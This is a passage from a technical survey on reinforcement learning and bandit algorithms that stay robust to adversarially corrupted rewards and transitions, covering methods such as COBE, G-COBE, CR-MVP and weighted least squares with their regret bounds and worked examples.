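ESTALL belongs to a family of methods known as reward-free exploration, which gather enough data to evaluate any policy without first aiming for high reward. Efficient methods of this kind exist for uncorrupted environments. Those of Kaufmann and colleagues (2020) and Ménard and colleagues (2020) compute an upper bound on the estimation error for each state and action, and send the agent where the bound is largest. Chen and colleagues considered a similar rule as a replacement for ESTALL. It would play the policy with the largest value of

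W(π) = Σ p̂_h^π(s)/n_h(s, π(s)),

where the sum runs over steps and states, p̂ is the estimated probability that the policy reaches the state at that step, and n counts earlier visits to the same state, action and step. The learner would stop once W is small for all policies.

Under corruption, they could guarantee only that this rule's error is of order C_tr²ε² + √C_tr·ε. The factor √C_tr multiplies the ordinary statistical error, so corruption would again multiply the part of the regret that grows with K. They left open whether a better error estimate or a different outer algorithm could avoid this. It is unclear whether anyone has since made reward-free exploration both efficient and as robust as ESTALL. Later in 2021, Wei and colleagues returned to the original problem of keeping regret low and found an efficient algorithm that does not estimate every policy.

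## Late 2021: known corruption, and choosing among guesses when it is unknown

If the designer knows how much corruption C to expect, UCBVI with larger bonuses has regret of order √K + C, without layers of learners or a list of policies. Designers rarely know C, and Wei and colleagues later showed how to reach the same rate without it. Their method runs several copies of the modified UCBVI with different guesses for C, and drops a guess when the rewards show that it is too low.

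### A bonus that allows for corruption

The bonuses in UCBVI account for random noise but not corruption. If C of the N observations of a state and action are false, and each is wrong by at most H, their sum changes by at most CH and their average by at most CH/N. Adding CH/N to the bonus makes the estimates optimistic again, wherever the adversary places its C false observations.

The modified UCBVI that Lykouris and colleagues compared with SUPERVISED.C uses a term of this kind, with an extra factor of H because they count corrupted episodes. Wei and colleagues restate the algorithm for rewards that total at most 1 per episode and call it Robust UCBVI. Its bonus is

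b(s,a) = min{2√(2 ln(64SAHK²/δ)/N(s,a)) + C/N(s,a), 1}.

The last term has no H because their measure of corruption already includes that factor.

Over N visits to a state and action, the new term adds up to about CH ln N, so it contributes regret of order CSA over all SA pairs, up to logarithms and powers of H. The noise term still adds up to order √(SAK), as in ordinary UCBVI. Because noise and corruption have separate terms in the bonus, C is added to √K in the regret rather than multiplying it.

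In the earlier two-armed example with means of 0.9 and 0.5, 111 false zeros, or about 100 units of corruption, made UCB abandon the better arm. Suppose the designer adds 100/n to the index of an arm with n pulls. The zeros lower the better arm's average by at most 100/n, so its index stays above 0.9 with high probability. The learner then pulls the worse arm only while 0.5 + √(27.6/n) + 100/n exceeds 0.9, or about 560 times, and loses about 225 in total instead of 400,000.

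The extra term makes the learner explore more even if nobody tampers with the rewards. In an uncorrupted run, the limit on pulls of the worse arm would be about 173 without the term, and about 257,000 with a guess of 100,000 instead of 100. A guess that is too low brings back the original failure.

### What any learner must pay

In *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP* (2021), Wu, Yang and colleagues analysed a similar algorithm for a strong adversary and known C. After each action, their adversary may replace the reward and next state that the agent observes, but it doesn't alter the true state. The agent may therefore choose its next action for a state it isn't in.

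Their algorithm, CR-MVP (corruption-robust monotonic value propagation), runs the same backward recursion as UCBVI on the observed data. Corruption can change the number of recorded visits to any state and action by at most C, so the noise terms in the bonus use n − C in place of n. They also use the observed variance of the next state's value, like UCBVI's finer bonus. The term for corruption is

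2·min{2C/|n − C|, 1}.

Since the total reward is at most 1, this term alone gives an action the highest possible value until the agent has recorded 5C visits to it in that state. These visits can waste at most 5CSA episodes, each worth at most 1. After that the term falls like 4C/n, and its sum grows only logarithmically. The regret is of order

√(SAK) + S²A + CSA,

up to logarithmic factors, including those in H. In their slides, Wu and colleagues define C as the number of corrupted time steps. The abstract of the published version, *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021), refers to corrupted episodes instead, which can be fewer by a factor of up to H.

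They also prove that a loss of order CSA is unavoidable against this adversary once K is at least 2CSA. The argument is easiest to follow for a bandit with A arms, where one arm gives a reward of 1/2 and all the others seem to give none.

- If the learner tries every arm at least C times, it loses about C/2 on each of the A − 1 bad arms, which is of order CA in total.
- If it tries some arm fewer than C times, that arm may in fact pay 1, with the adversary replacing every reward from it by zero. The learner sees exactly the same data in both cases, so it keeps preferring the arm that pays 1/2 and loses about K/2.

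The factor A appears because a strong adversary uses its corruption only on pulls that happen. In bandits, Hu and Chen's version of BARBAR avoids this factor against a weak adversary, which has to tamper with an arm before it knows whether the learner will pull it. For one state and a strong adversary, *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives an upper bound with the same dependence on C. When the learner knows C, action elimination with wider confidence intervals has regret of order Σ log K/Δ(a) + A·C.

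### Decoding errors as corruption

Wu and colleagues studied false observations partly because they arise without an attacker. In a block MDP, the environment has a finite number of hidden states, and the agent sees only a rich observation, such as a camera image, that the hidden state generates. No two hidden states generate the same observation, so in principle a decoding function can recover the state from the observation, but a function learned from data makes mistakes.

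If the decoder reports state s′ instead of the true state s, the effect is the same as if an adversary had replaced s with s′. With an error rate of ε, the number of false observations over K episodes of H steps is about εHK, up to a logarithmic factor. For ε = 0.001 and a million five-step episodes, this is about 5,000. The designer chooses ε and therefore knows the corruption level C, so CR-MVP applies.

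Under certain assumptions, an existing method named PCID can learn a decoder with error rate ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. Adding this cost to the regret of CR-MVP gives

poly(H,S,A)/ε + εSAHK + √(SAK).

Setting ε near 1/√K makes every term of order √K. According to the published abstract, the algorithm was the first computationally efficient one for block MDPs with regret of this order.

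### Unknown corruption and a strong adversary

A learner that doesn't know C cannot achieve regret of order √K + C against a strong adversary. Wu and colleagues show that if an algorithm's regret is at most of order √K + K^α C^β for every C and K, then α + β/2 must be at least 1. A corruption term that does not depend on K (α = 0) must therefore be at least C², and one that is linear in C (β = 1) must be at least C√K.

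Two arms are enough to see why. Suppose arm 1 gives reward 1/2, arm 2 gives reward 0, and there is no corruption. A learner with regret √K can pull arm 2 at most about 2√K times. Now suppose arm 2 actually gives reward 1, but a strong adversary reports 0 whenever the learner pulls it. The learner sees the same data, so it again pulls arm 2 at most about 2√K times, and the adversary needs only about 2√K units of corruption. The learner loses 1/2 in almost every round, so its regret is of order K when C is of order √K, which requires α + β/2 ≥ 1.

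This confirms, for bounds of this form, Chen and colleagues' conjecture that a squared dependence on C is unavoidable against a strong adversary. It does not apply to a weak adversary, which cannot wait for the rare pulls of arm 2. Wei and colleagues assume a weak adversary and use random choices to exploit this limitation.

### COBE: testing guesses by their rewards

Wei and colleagues treat unknown corruption as a problem of model selection. Each guess for C is a model of the world, and for each guess there is a base algorithm that works well if the guess is high enough. Their method, COBE (corruption-robustness through balancing and elimination), chooses among these base algorithms while they run. With Robust UCBVI as the base algorithm, it works as follows:

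1. It starts one copy for each guess 2^i, from a lowest guess 2^m near √K up to the largest total corruption that is possible, about HK.
2. Before each episode, it draws one copy at random. The copy with the lowest guess has a probability of slightly over 1/2, the next copy 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. The copy it draws plays the whole episode and is the only one to receive the data.
3. For every copy i, it adds up the rewards R_i that the copy has earned and divides the sum by the copy's probability α_i. This estimates what the copy would have earned by playing every episode.
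4. For every pair of copies with i < j, it checks whether

   R_i/α_i + B_i/α_i < R_j/α_j − margin_j.

Here B_i is the most regret that copy i should have if its guess is high enough.
5. If the inequality holds for any pair, it removes the copy with the lowest guess, shifts the probabilities to the remaining guesses, and restarts their copies without the old data.

The margin in step 4 covers the randomness of the draws and of the rewards, as well as any corruption that may have inflated copy j's rewards. After k episodes, it is

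8√(k log(K/δ)/α_j) + 8(log(K/δ) + θ_j)/α_j,

where θ_j is the amount of corruption that copy j is set to tolerate.

This tolerance can be much lower than the guess, because copy i plays only in randomly chosen episodes and receives on average a fraction α_i of the corruption. Wei and colleagues set θ_i to 1.25·α_i·2^i plus 21·log(K/δ) times the largest possible corruption of one episode. With a million episodes and a lowest guess of 1,024, the expected share α_i·2^i is about 512 for every copy. If δ = 0.01 and an episode can contain at most one unit of corruption, every copy tolerates about 1,030 units. The copies therefore use almost the same bonuses and differ mainly in how often they play.

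The chain of doors from earlier illustrates the test. With the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the side room is worth 0.20 and going forward through the doors is worth 0.51. If the adversary uses 3,000 units of corruption early in the run, the copy with guess 1,024 receives about 1,500 of them, which is more than it can tolerate, and it may settle on the side room. The next copy receives about 750 and learns to go forward.

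The estimated difference between the two copies then grows by about 0.31 per episode, while the margin grows mainly with the square root of the number of episodes. If we set the factors of S, A and H in B_i to 1, the test detects the difference after about 220,000 episodes. By then the misled copy has played half of those episodes and lost about 34,000, far more than √K + C = 4,000, because the constants in the margin are large.

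COBE removes the copy with the lowest guess even if the pair that satisfies the inequality doesn't include that copy. If C were at most the lowest guess, all the guesses would be high enough and, with high probability, no pair would satisfy the inequality. Any pair that does satisfy it is therefore evidence that the lowest guess is too low.

### Why the regret is of order √K + C

This sketch of the proof leaves out logarithms and factors of S, A and H. If C is at most the lowest guess, COBE removes nothing. Each copy has regret of order √K + 2^m, and there are only about log K copies. The lowest guess is near √K, so this case covers all corruption up to about √K, and the total regret is of order √K.

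If C is larger, some copies may be misled. Call the copy with the lowest guess that is at least C the adequate copy, and let α be its probability. The proof then has four steps:

1. The adequate copy and all copies with higher guesses receive no more corruption than they tolerate, so their own regret is again of order √K + 2^m.
2. As long as the test has found no violation, the scaled reward of a misled copy cannot be far below that of the adequate copy. Apart from the misled copy's permitted regret, the shortfall is at most of order √(K/α) + θ/α, where θ is the adequate copy's tolerance.
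3. The ratio θ/α is of order C, because the adequate copy's guess is less than 2C and θ is about α times that guess.
4. The probability α is at least √K/(4C), because the lowest guess is at least √K. This makes √(K/α) at most 2√(C√K), which is never more than C + √K.

The scaled shortfall is what a misled copy would lose by playing every episode. Together, the misled copies play no more than the full set of episodes, so their combined loss is of the same order. For C = 10,000 and K = 1,000,000 episodes, the adequate copy uses the guess 16,384 and plays once in 32 episodes. √(K/α) is then about 5,700, which is less than √K + C = 11,000.

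Restarts add only a logarithmic factor because each one raises the lowest guess to the next power of two, and with high probability they stop once this guess reaches C. In BARBAR-RL, by contrast, the adversary can force the learner to repeat an epoch many times with the same false gaps, which produces the squared term.

COBE also avoids the factor of C that multiplies √K in SUPERVISED.C. In SUPERVISED.C, a layer that tolerates C corrupted episodes takes control in only about one episode in C. The adequate copy in COBE is used at least √K/4 times as often, and the copy with the lowest guess suffices when C is below √K. COBE doesn't need one copy to have data from the states another copy visits, because it evaluates copies only by the rewards of whole episodes.

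COBE builds on regret balancing, an earlier technique that runs several learners so that their regret bounds stay about equal. Wei and colleagues explain that earlier versions usually choose the learners deterministically, so every learner has to allow for the whole amount of corruption, which gives weak guarantees. When the learners are chosen at random, each has to allow for only its share of the corruption.

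With Robust UCBVI as the base algorithm, the full bound is

poly(H) · (√(SAK) + S²A + SA·C),

up to logarithmic factors. This is the same order that Robust UCBVI reaches when it knows C. COBE is also efficient, since it runs only about log K copies of an ordinary planning algorithm. The term linear in C is unavoidable, but the argument of Wu and colleagues doesn't show that the factor SA is, because it relies on a strong adversary.

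### The three bounds for a million episodes

The table gives the worst-case bounds of the three methods for unknown C at K = 10⁶, ignoring constants, logarithms and the factors of S, A and H.

| Algorithm | Bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERVISED.C | (1 + C)√K + C² | 11,100 | 111,000 | 2,001,000 |
| BARBAR-RL | √K + C² | 1,100 | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |
| COBE | √K + C | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

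With rewards scaled to total at most 1 per episode, no learner can lose more than a million over the run. For C = 1,000, only COBE's bound is below this limit, and even for C = 100,000 it is only 101,000. The comparison is approximate because the three methods measure corruption differently. BARBAR-RL would also compare better if only rewards were corrupted, because the squared term in its bound would disappear.

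The omitted factors also favour COBE over BARBAR-RL. As Wei and colleagues restate the bounds, COBE's bound multiplies √K by √(SA) and BARBAR-RL's multiplies it by √(S⁴A³), ignoring powers of H. For the river, these factors are about 3.2 and 71.

Methods for non-stationary environments, whose rules may change over time, also apply to corruption. In this setting, the bound of Wei and Luo (2021) becomes √K + C^{1/3}K^{2/3}, or about 101,000 for K = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000. It takes this form because it must cover lasting changes as well as isolated ones.

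### G-COBE and the policy gap

COBE's regret bound is never better than √K, even when the best policy is much better than the others and there is no corruption. Wei and colleagues' second algorithm, G-COBE, has regret of order min{1/Δ_pol, √K} + C, where Δ_pol is the policy gap.

The main obstacle is that comparing learners by their rewards generally costs about √K by itself, a limit that earlier work on model selection had proved. G-COBE gets around it by using the base algorithms to find the best policy, then comparing that single policy with all the others. Leaving out constants and factors of S, A and H, it does the following, starting with a small threshold 2^m:

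1. It runs steps 2 to 4 of COBE for about 4^m episodes, with 2^m as the lowest guess and somewhat different probabilities. If the test finds a violation, it doubles the threshold and starts again.
2. Otherwise, it takes the policy that the copy with the lowest guess played most often as its candidate.
3. It runs a procedure called TwoModelSelect, which usually plays the candidate and sometimes an alternative learner that may use any other policy. If this procedure rejects the candidate, G-COBE doubles the threshold and returns to step 1.
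4. If the threshold reaches about √K, it runs ordinary COBE for the remaining episodes.

With high probability, the candidate is the best policy once 2^m is well above 1/Δ_pol + C. The regret of the copy with the lowest guess is then at most of order 2^m. Each episode with a worse policy adds at least Δ_pol to that regret, so the copy can play worse policies only about 2^m/Δ_pol times. It plays in at least about half of the 4^m episodes, which is much more than 2^m/Δ_pol because 2^m is much larger than 1/Δ_pol. With the constants in the proof, worse policies make up at most 3/11 of the copy's episodes.

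TwoModelSelect has to keep testing the candidate, because corruption in step 1 may have produced the wrong one. It keeps an estimate Δ̂ of the candidate's advantage per episode, which starts at 2^{−m}. It divides the run into epochs of at most M episodes, with M = 1/Δ̂² at first, and does the following:

1. In each episode, it plays the alternative learner with probability 1/(2MΔ̂²) and the candidate otherwise.
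2. It estimates the advantage from the rewards, scaled by these probabilities as in COBE. If the advantage is clearly less than Δ̂/2 per episode, it divides Δ̂ by 1.25. If the total advantage exceeds 3MΔ̂ by a margin, it multiplies Δ̂ by 1.25. Either change ends the epoch.
3. It sets the maximum length of the next epoch to twice the number of episodes just played plus 1/Δ̂², and restarts the alternative learner.
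4. It rejects the candidate if Δ̂ falls below its starting value or if there are more than 3 log²K epochs.

The alternative learner therefore plays about 1/(2Δ̂²) times in a full epoch, however long the epoch is. For Δ̂ = 0.1, it plays about 50 times, whether the epoch has 100, 300 or 700 episodes. If the alternative policies do much worse than expected from Δ̂, the procedure raises Δ̂ and plays them less often.

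If the candidate is the best policy, the regret in each epoch is at most about 1/Δ̂, which is no more than 2^m. If another policy is better, the alternative learner eventually collects more reward and the procedure rejects the candidate, after regret of order 2^m + C. With high probability, the threshold stops rising once it is of order 1/Δ_pol + C, so the total regret is also of that order.

The alternative learner is a version of COBE that must be able to play every policy except the candidate. Wei and colleagues build it by making one copy of the MDP for each state. In the copy for state s, the agent may not take the candidate's action in s. Any other policy differs from the candidate in at least one state, so it is available in that state's copy. The copies share data, which keeps the regret bound of the same order as for a single MDP.

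G-COBE's full bound is

poly(H) · (min{S²A/Δ_pol, √(S²AK)} + S²A + SA·C),

so its worst-case term is larger than COBE's by a factor of √S. The constants are also large, since one of the quantities behind the leading term contains a factor of 10⁴. The theorem further assumes a fixed starting state and a single best policy. In the river, both actions are worth the same at the last step, so many policies are equally good. The gap is then zero by the definition of Wei and colleagues, and G-COBE's guarantee is no better than √K. Chen and colleagues ignore such ties, which makes the gap 0.4096.

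### Can GapComplexity replace the policy gap?

Wei and colleagues leave open whether a learner that doesn't know C can achieve min{GapComplexity, √K} + C. Such a bound would be better when mistakes matter mainly in rarely visited states. In the earlier example with an action gap of 1 and a policy gap of 0.001, 1/Δ_pol is 1,000. This equals √K for a million episodes, so G-COBE would gain nothing from the large action gap.

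G-COBE depends on the policy gap because it has to identify one complete policy, including the actions to take in rarely visited states. Robust UCBVI achieves the better bound up to factors of S, A and H, but requires C to be known. SUPERVISED.C also comes close to that bound and works without knowing C, but its bound multiplies GapComplexity by C.

As of 2026, the question still seems to be open when transitions may be corrupted. Tiancheng Jin, Huang and Luo proved bounds based on action gaps in 2021, but these bounds and those in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* hold only when the adversary does not corrupt the transitions.

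## Linear models: why least squares pays more, and how weighting repairs it

The bounds so far grow with the number of states, so they are not useful when that number is huge or infinite. The usual remedy is to describe each state and action by d known numbers, called features, and to learn how rewards and transitions depend on them. The learner can then apply what it finds in one state to states it has never visited, but false data from one state can also distort its estimates for others. If the designer knows C, enlarging the bonuses keeps regret at order √K + C when there are finitely many states, but still leaves regret of order √(CK) in linear models.

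### Linear MDPs and LSVI-UCB

In a linear MDP, every state-action pair has a known feature vector φ(s,a) of length at most 1, and

r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·ρ, P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·ν(s′),

where the vectors ρ and ν(s′) are unknown. If the features are non-negative and add up to 1, each pair is a blend of d prototypes. An action with features (0.7, 0.3) earns 70% of the first prototype's reward plus 30% of the second's, and its next-state probabilities mix in the same proportions.

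Substituting these formulas into the Bellman equation gives Q_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w_h, with w_h = ρ + Σ ν(s′)V_{h+1}(s′). The learner therefore has to estimate only d numbers per step, regardless of the number of states.

The standard algorithm is LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), which Chi Jin, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020. Before each episode, it does the following:

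1. It computes the matrix Λ = I + Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ, where the sum runs over past visits.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it fits w_h by least squares. The target for visit i is r_i + V̄_{h+1}(s′_i), the observed reward plus the estimated value of the observed next state.
3. It sets Q̄_h(s,a) to φ·w_h + β·u(φ), capped at the largest possible value, where u(φ) = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). V̄_h(s) is again the largest Q̄_h(s,a) over actions.
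4. It plays the greedy policy for the whole episode.

The uncertainty u(φ) is small when many past visits had features similar to φ. Finite MDPs are a special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Then d = SA and u = 1/√(N(s,a) + 1), which gives the square-root bonus of UCBVI.

A visit with high uncertainty enlarges Λ, which lowers the uncertainty of later visits. As a result, the squared uncertainties over the run sum to about d log K, and the uncertainties themselves sum to at most about √(dK). Without corruption, β is of order d, so the regret is of order √(d³K), ignoring logarithms and factors of H.

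### What false data do to a least-squares fit

If the target of sample i is off by c_i, the estimate at φ shifts by

Σ c_i φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i, which is at most u(φ) · Σ |c_i| u(φ_i).

With finitely many states, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i is 1/(N + 1) if sample i comes from the same state and action, and zero otherwise. Corruption therefore shifts the estimate by at most about C/N, a bound that shrinks with every visit to that pair. With general features, a corrupted sample also shifts the estimates for other states and actions. Its influence depends on its uncertainty u(φ_i), which can stay high while the learner collects data elsewhere.

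Each uncertainty u(φ_i) is at most 1, so the sum of |c_i| u(φ_i) is at most C. A designer who knows C can account for this by adding C to β, but the bonuses then add up to (d + C)√(dK), so C still multiplies √K. Lykouris and colleagues obtain this rate, up to factors of H, by combining LSVI-UCB with a technique from robust statistics.

For unknown C, they extended the layers of SUPERVISED.C to linear MDPs in April 2020, in a revision of their 2019 paper. The regret is of order

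(C + 1) · √(dK) · (C + √A + d),

up to logarithms and powers of H. This is roughly the bound for known C multiplied by another factor of C, like the one that multiplies √K for finite state spaces. Because of the term C²√K, and ignoring other factors, the bound is useful only while C is below K^{1/4}, or about 32 corrupted episodes in a million. For finite state spaces the corresponding limit is √K, or 1,000.

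### A hundred false rewards and a million rounds

Wei and colleagues use a one-dimensional contextual bandit to show that the multiplicative bound for the natural robust version of least squares is not just the result of a loose proof. The actions available in this bandit change from round to round, so it corresponds to a linear MDP with H = 1 and a varying initial state.

In the example, each action is a number, and its true reward is θ times that number, without noise. The learner knows this but doesn't know that θ = 1. For the first 100 of a million rounds, the learner chooses between −1 and 1, and the adversary reverses the sign of every reward. For the remaining rounds, the learner chooses between −0.01 and 0.01, and the adversary does nothing.

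After 100 rounds, the estimate of θ is close to −1. Every later observation supports θ = 1, but least squares weights each observation by the square of the action, which is now 0.0001. The learner therefore needs 100/0.0001, or a million, uncorrupted observations to offset the 100 corrupted ones. Until then, it keeps choosing −0.01 and loses 0.02 per round. Its total regret is about 20,200, while the total corruption is 200.

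Larger bonuses do not help here because the two actions always have the same uncertainty and so receive the same bonus. The choice then depends only on the sign of the estimate. In the earlier example with two independent arms, a bonus of C/n worked because the learner had pulled the better arm less often, which gave that arm the larger bonus.

If the adversary corrupts the first C rounds and the later actions have size √(C/K), the regret is of order √(CK). This holds even if the learner knows C and widens its confidence set accordingly.

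The problem disappears when the set of actions never changes. The learner can then pick a small set of actions that covers all directions and repeat each many times, so no sample it uses has high uncertainty. Wei and colleagues achieve √K + C for this case with an efficient elimination method. In an MDP, the agent cannot arrange its data this way because it does not control which states it reaches. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) likewise notes that elimination does not apply when the available actions vary over time.

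### Two bounds from 2021

Wei and colleagues replace the crude bound on the sum of |c_i| u(φ_i) with one that uses the size of each corruption. Measured with the current matrix Λ, the squared uncertainties of all past samples add up to at most d. For one step per episode, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

Σ |c_i| u(φ_i) ≤ √(d · Σ c_i²).

Multiplying by the total of the uncertainties, about √(dK), gives a regret term of d·√(K Σ c_k²). The square root is the corruption measure C_rms:

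C_rms = √(K · Σ c_k²), where c_k is the corruption of episode k.

C_rms is never smaller than C, and equals it when the adversary spreads its corruption evenly across episodes. If the adversary adds 0.0001 units to each of a million episodes, both are 100. If it instead adds one unit to each of 100 of those episodes, C is still 100 but C_rms is 10,000. When no episode contains more than one unit, C_rms is at most √(CK), the rate in the example.

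The learner does not know C_rms, so Wei and colleagues run several copies of the modified LSVI-UCB under COBE, which uses rewards to reject guesses that are too low. With total rewards scaled to at most 1 per episode, the regret is of order

√(d³HK) + H√K + d·C_rms.

The method is efficient. Its regret grows more slowly with C than that of the linear version of SUPERVISED.C and, unlike that version's, does not depend on the number of actions. However, the regret can still include a term in which C multiplies K under the square root.

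To replace C_rms with C, Wei and colleagues gave up least squares. Their second base algorithm, Robust VARLin, adapts a clipping technique that Zihan Zhang and colleagues developed in 2021 to exploit low-variance rewards. A least-squares fit balances the residuals, the differences between predictions and targets, after weighting them by the features. Long feature vectors therefore count for more. VARLin limits this influence as follows:

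1. For a direction ξ and a level ℓ, it gives sample i the weight φ_i·ξ, clipped to lie between −ℓ and ℓ.
2. It keeps a parameter vector only if its weighted residuals add up to no more than about ℓ·(√(dHK) + C). The vector has to pass this test for every direction, for every step of the episode and for levels 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
3. Among the vectors that pass, it picks the one that promises the highest value at the initial state.

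With clipping, C units of corruption can change the sum by at most ℓC. In the one-dimensional example, a clipping level of ℓ = 0.01 reduces the weight of each false observation from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the weights of later observations unchanged. Ignoring constants and the allowance for noise, the learner can then rule out θ = −1 after about 10,000 genuine observations instead of a million.

Under COBE, this method has regret of order

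H·d^{4.5}√K + H·d⁴·C.

The corruption term is now additive, but no efficient method is known for the search in step 3, because the set of surviving vectors is not convex and has a constraint for every direction. The bound also grows with a very high power of the dimension d. For d = 10, the leading term alone exceeds K until K reaches d⁹, or a billion episodes.

### Weighting samples by their uncertainty

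*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents a much simpler fix, which keeps least squares but gives less weight to samples with high uncertainty. The algorithm, CW-OFUL, is for contextual bandits with a strong adversary, which also sees the true reward before changing it by c_k. The total corruption C is the sum of |c_k|.

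When sample k arrives, the learner computes its uncertainty from the data so far and fixes its weight:

weight_k = min{1, α/u(φ_k)}.

The learner then fits the parameters by weighted least squares and uses the same sample weights in Λ. Samples with uncertainty below the threshold α get full weight, and a sample with uncertainty 10α gets one tenth of that. The weights depend only on the features, so the learner does not need to detect which rewards are false.

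The regret bound follows in four steps, leaving out constants and logarithms:

1. The corruption in the estimate is now at most u(φ) times the sum of |c_i| · weight_i · u(φ_i). Uncertainties only fall as data accumulate, so weight_i · u(φ_i) never exceeds α. The sum is therefore at most αC.
2. In a linear bandit, covering the noise requires a β of order √d, so β has to be √d + αC in total. Setting α = √d/C makes both parts √d.
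3. In rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to at most √(dK), as without corruption. Multiplying by β gives d√K.
4. In the other rounds, weight_k · u(φ_k) is exactly α, so u(φ_k) equals weight_k · u(φ_k)²/α. The weighted squares add up to about d, which makes the total uncertainty in these rounds about d/α = √d·C. Multiplying by β gives dC.

The regret is therefore of order d√K + dC. Step 4 of the proof needs care because the obvious approach, bounding all the weights from below by the smallest one (of order α), is too loose. He and colleagues point out that it gives a total uncertainty of √(dK)/α, which brings back a regret of order C√(dK) when α = √d/C.

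In the one-dimensional example, C is 200 and α is 1/200 = 0.005. The first false reward has uncertainty 1 and gets a weight of 0.005, and the 100 false rewards together count as much as 0.56 ordinary observations. The estimate becomes positive after about 8,300 further rounds instead of a million, and total regret falls from about 20,200 to about 370.

Two lower bounds show that regret of order d√K + dC is optimal up to logarithms. Even without corruption, any learner has regret of at least order d√K on some problem. Bogunovic and colleagues (2021) proved that a strong adversary can force regret of order dC even if the learner knows C. When the smallest gap between a best action and any other is Δ, CW-OFUL also has regret of order d²/Δ + dC.

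### One false sample in two dimensions

Suppose the features have two coordinates, and the learner has taken 10,000 actions along the first axis and none along the second. It expects C = 10, so α = √2/10 ≈ 0.14. It now takes an action of length 1 along the second axis, and the adversary lowers the reward by 1.

Ordinary least squares gives the sample a weight of 1, which raises the entry of Λ for the second axis from 1 to 2 and shifts the estimated coefficient by 1/2. Weighted least squares gives the sample a weight of 0.14, so the entry rises to 1.14 and the coefficient shifts by 0.14/1.14, or about 0.12.

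If the adversary had instead corrupted an action along the first axis, the uncertainty would have been 0.01, well below α, and the sample would have received full weight. But the coefficient would have moved by only 0.0001, because there were 10,000 other samples along that axis.

Weighting slows learning when the data are uncorrupted. The learner needs about 87 samples instead of 49 to bring the uncertainty along the second axis down to α. The dC term accounts for this delay. If the designer expects no corruption, α is infinite, every weight is 1, and the method becomes ordinary least squares with optimism.

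### When the target is a next-step value

In a bandit, the regression target is a reward. In an MDP it also contains V̄_{h+1}(s′), which causes two complications.

A false transition changes the target through the estimated value of the next state, so it can cause an error up to H times as large as the error from a false reward. The Bellman measure of corruption already covers both kinds of error, and weighting works as before once c_i stands for this larger error. This weighting needs no estimate of how often a policy reaches a state, unlike the importance weighting that false transitions bias. If a false transition sends the agent to another state, the agent records an ordinary sample there.

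The other complication arises even without an adversary. As in UCBVI, V̄_{h+1} depends on the same data as the regression, so LSVI-UCB's proof has to cover every function the algorithm might produce. Each function is determined by a vector of d numbers and, because of the bonus, a d × d matrix. Covering about d² parameters instead of d raises β from √d to d, and the leading term from d√K to √(d³K). Weighting changes the entries of the matrix but not its size, so linear models avoid the harder covering problem that more general function classes can have.

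Ye and colleagues extended the weighting to value iteration in 2023. Their theorem covers a broad range of function classes. For d linear features, it gives regret of order H√(d³K) + HdC, if the covering argument counts d² parameters for the bonus. The learner has to know C, and the bound holds against a strong adversary. The method is computationally efficient in the linear case because the weighted regressions have closed-form solutions.

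The table leaves out logarithms and powers of H. The comparison is rough because the methods measure corruption differently.

| Method | Regret | Is C known? | Efficient? | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERVISED.C, linear version | C√(dK)·(C + √A + d) | No | Yes | Weak |
| COBE with LSVI-UCB | √(d³K) + d·C_rms | No | Yes | Weak |
| COBE with VARLin | d^{4.5}√K + d⁴C | No | No | Weak |
| Weighted value iteration | √(d³K) + dC | Yes | Yes | Strong |

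If 100 of a million episodes have one unit of corruption each, these bounds are about ten million, 11,000, 1,100 and 1,100, ignoring the factors of d and A. It is unclear whether later work has improved on weighted value iteration for linear MDPs.

### Models that are slightly wrong

The same bounds cover misspecification, where nobody tampers with the data but the true environment is not exactly linear. If the linear model is off by at most ε in every episode, C and C_rms are both at most εK. Because the error is spread evenly, the older efficient bound with C_rms then gives the same guarantee as the additive one. For contextual bandits, the best known dependence on misspecification is √d·εK. He and colleagues leave open whether weighting can achieve this instead of d·εK.

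A regret term proportional to εK keeps growing for as long as the learner runs. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) derives a condition that prevents this. Suppose the linear model is exact for the optimal policy, and its error elsewhere is at most a fraction ρ of the action's gap. The total error along the learner's path is then at most ρR in expectation, where R is the learner's regret. If R₀ is the regret measured in the linear model, then R ≤ R₀ + ρR, so R ≤ R₀/(1 − ρ).

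A corruption-robust learner can tolerate this misspecification because it acts as corruption of at most about ρR, where R is the learner's regret. If the learner's regret bound has the form X + Y·C, where C is the total corruption, then R is of order X whenever ρ is small compared with 1/Y. The model can then be badly wrong about poor actions, as long as it is accurate about good ones.

### How much the strong adversary adds

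CW-OFUL needs a value for C. If the designer sets it to √K, regret stays at d√K for every C up to √K but may grow linearly in K for larger C. He et al. prove that no algorithm can avoid this against a strong adversary. If an algorithm's regret without corruption is at most R_K, corruption of order R_K/d can force regret of order K. Against a weak adversary, they combine CW-OFUL with COBE and obtain regret of d√K + dC without knowing C.

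The same combination should work for linear MDPs, because COBE accepts any base algorithm with a suitable bound for known C. If so, an efficient learner could achieve regret of order √K + C against a weak adversary, ignoring other factors.

A strong adversary can cause a large loss by corrupting transitions alone. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) builds an MDP with four states and d actions, in which each step of the episode is a separate bandit problem. At each step one action is best, and any other loses 1/2. The first C times the learner tries the best action, the adversary makes its transitions look like those of the other actions. As in the bandit argument of Wu and colleagues, the learner then has to try actions about C times each, so its expected loss at that step is of order dC.

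For linear bandits, we now know exactly how much regret a strong adversary adds. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) lists lower bounds on regret of d√K + √d·C for weak adversaries and d√K + dC for strong ones. With 100 features, the corruption term is ten times as large for the strong adversary for the same C. However, C for a weak adversary counts the largest change to any action, so it can be larger.

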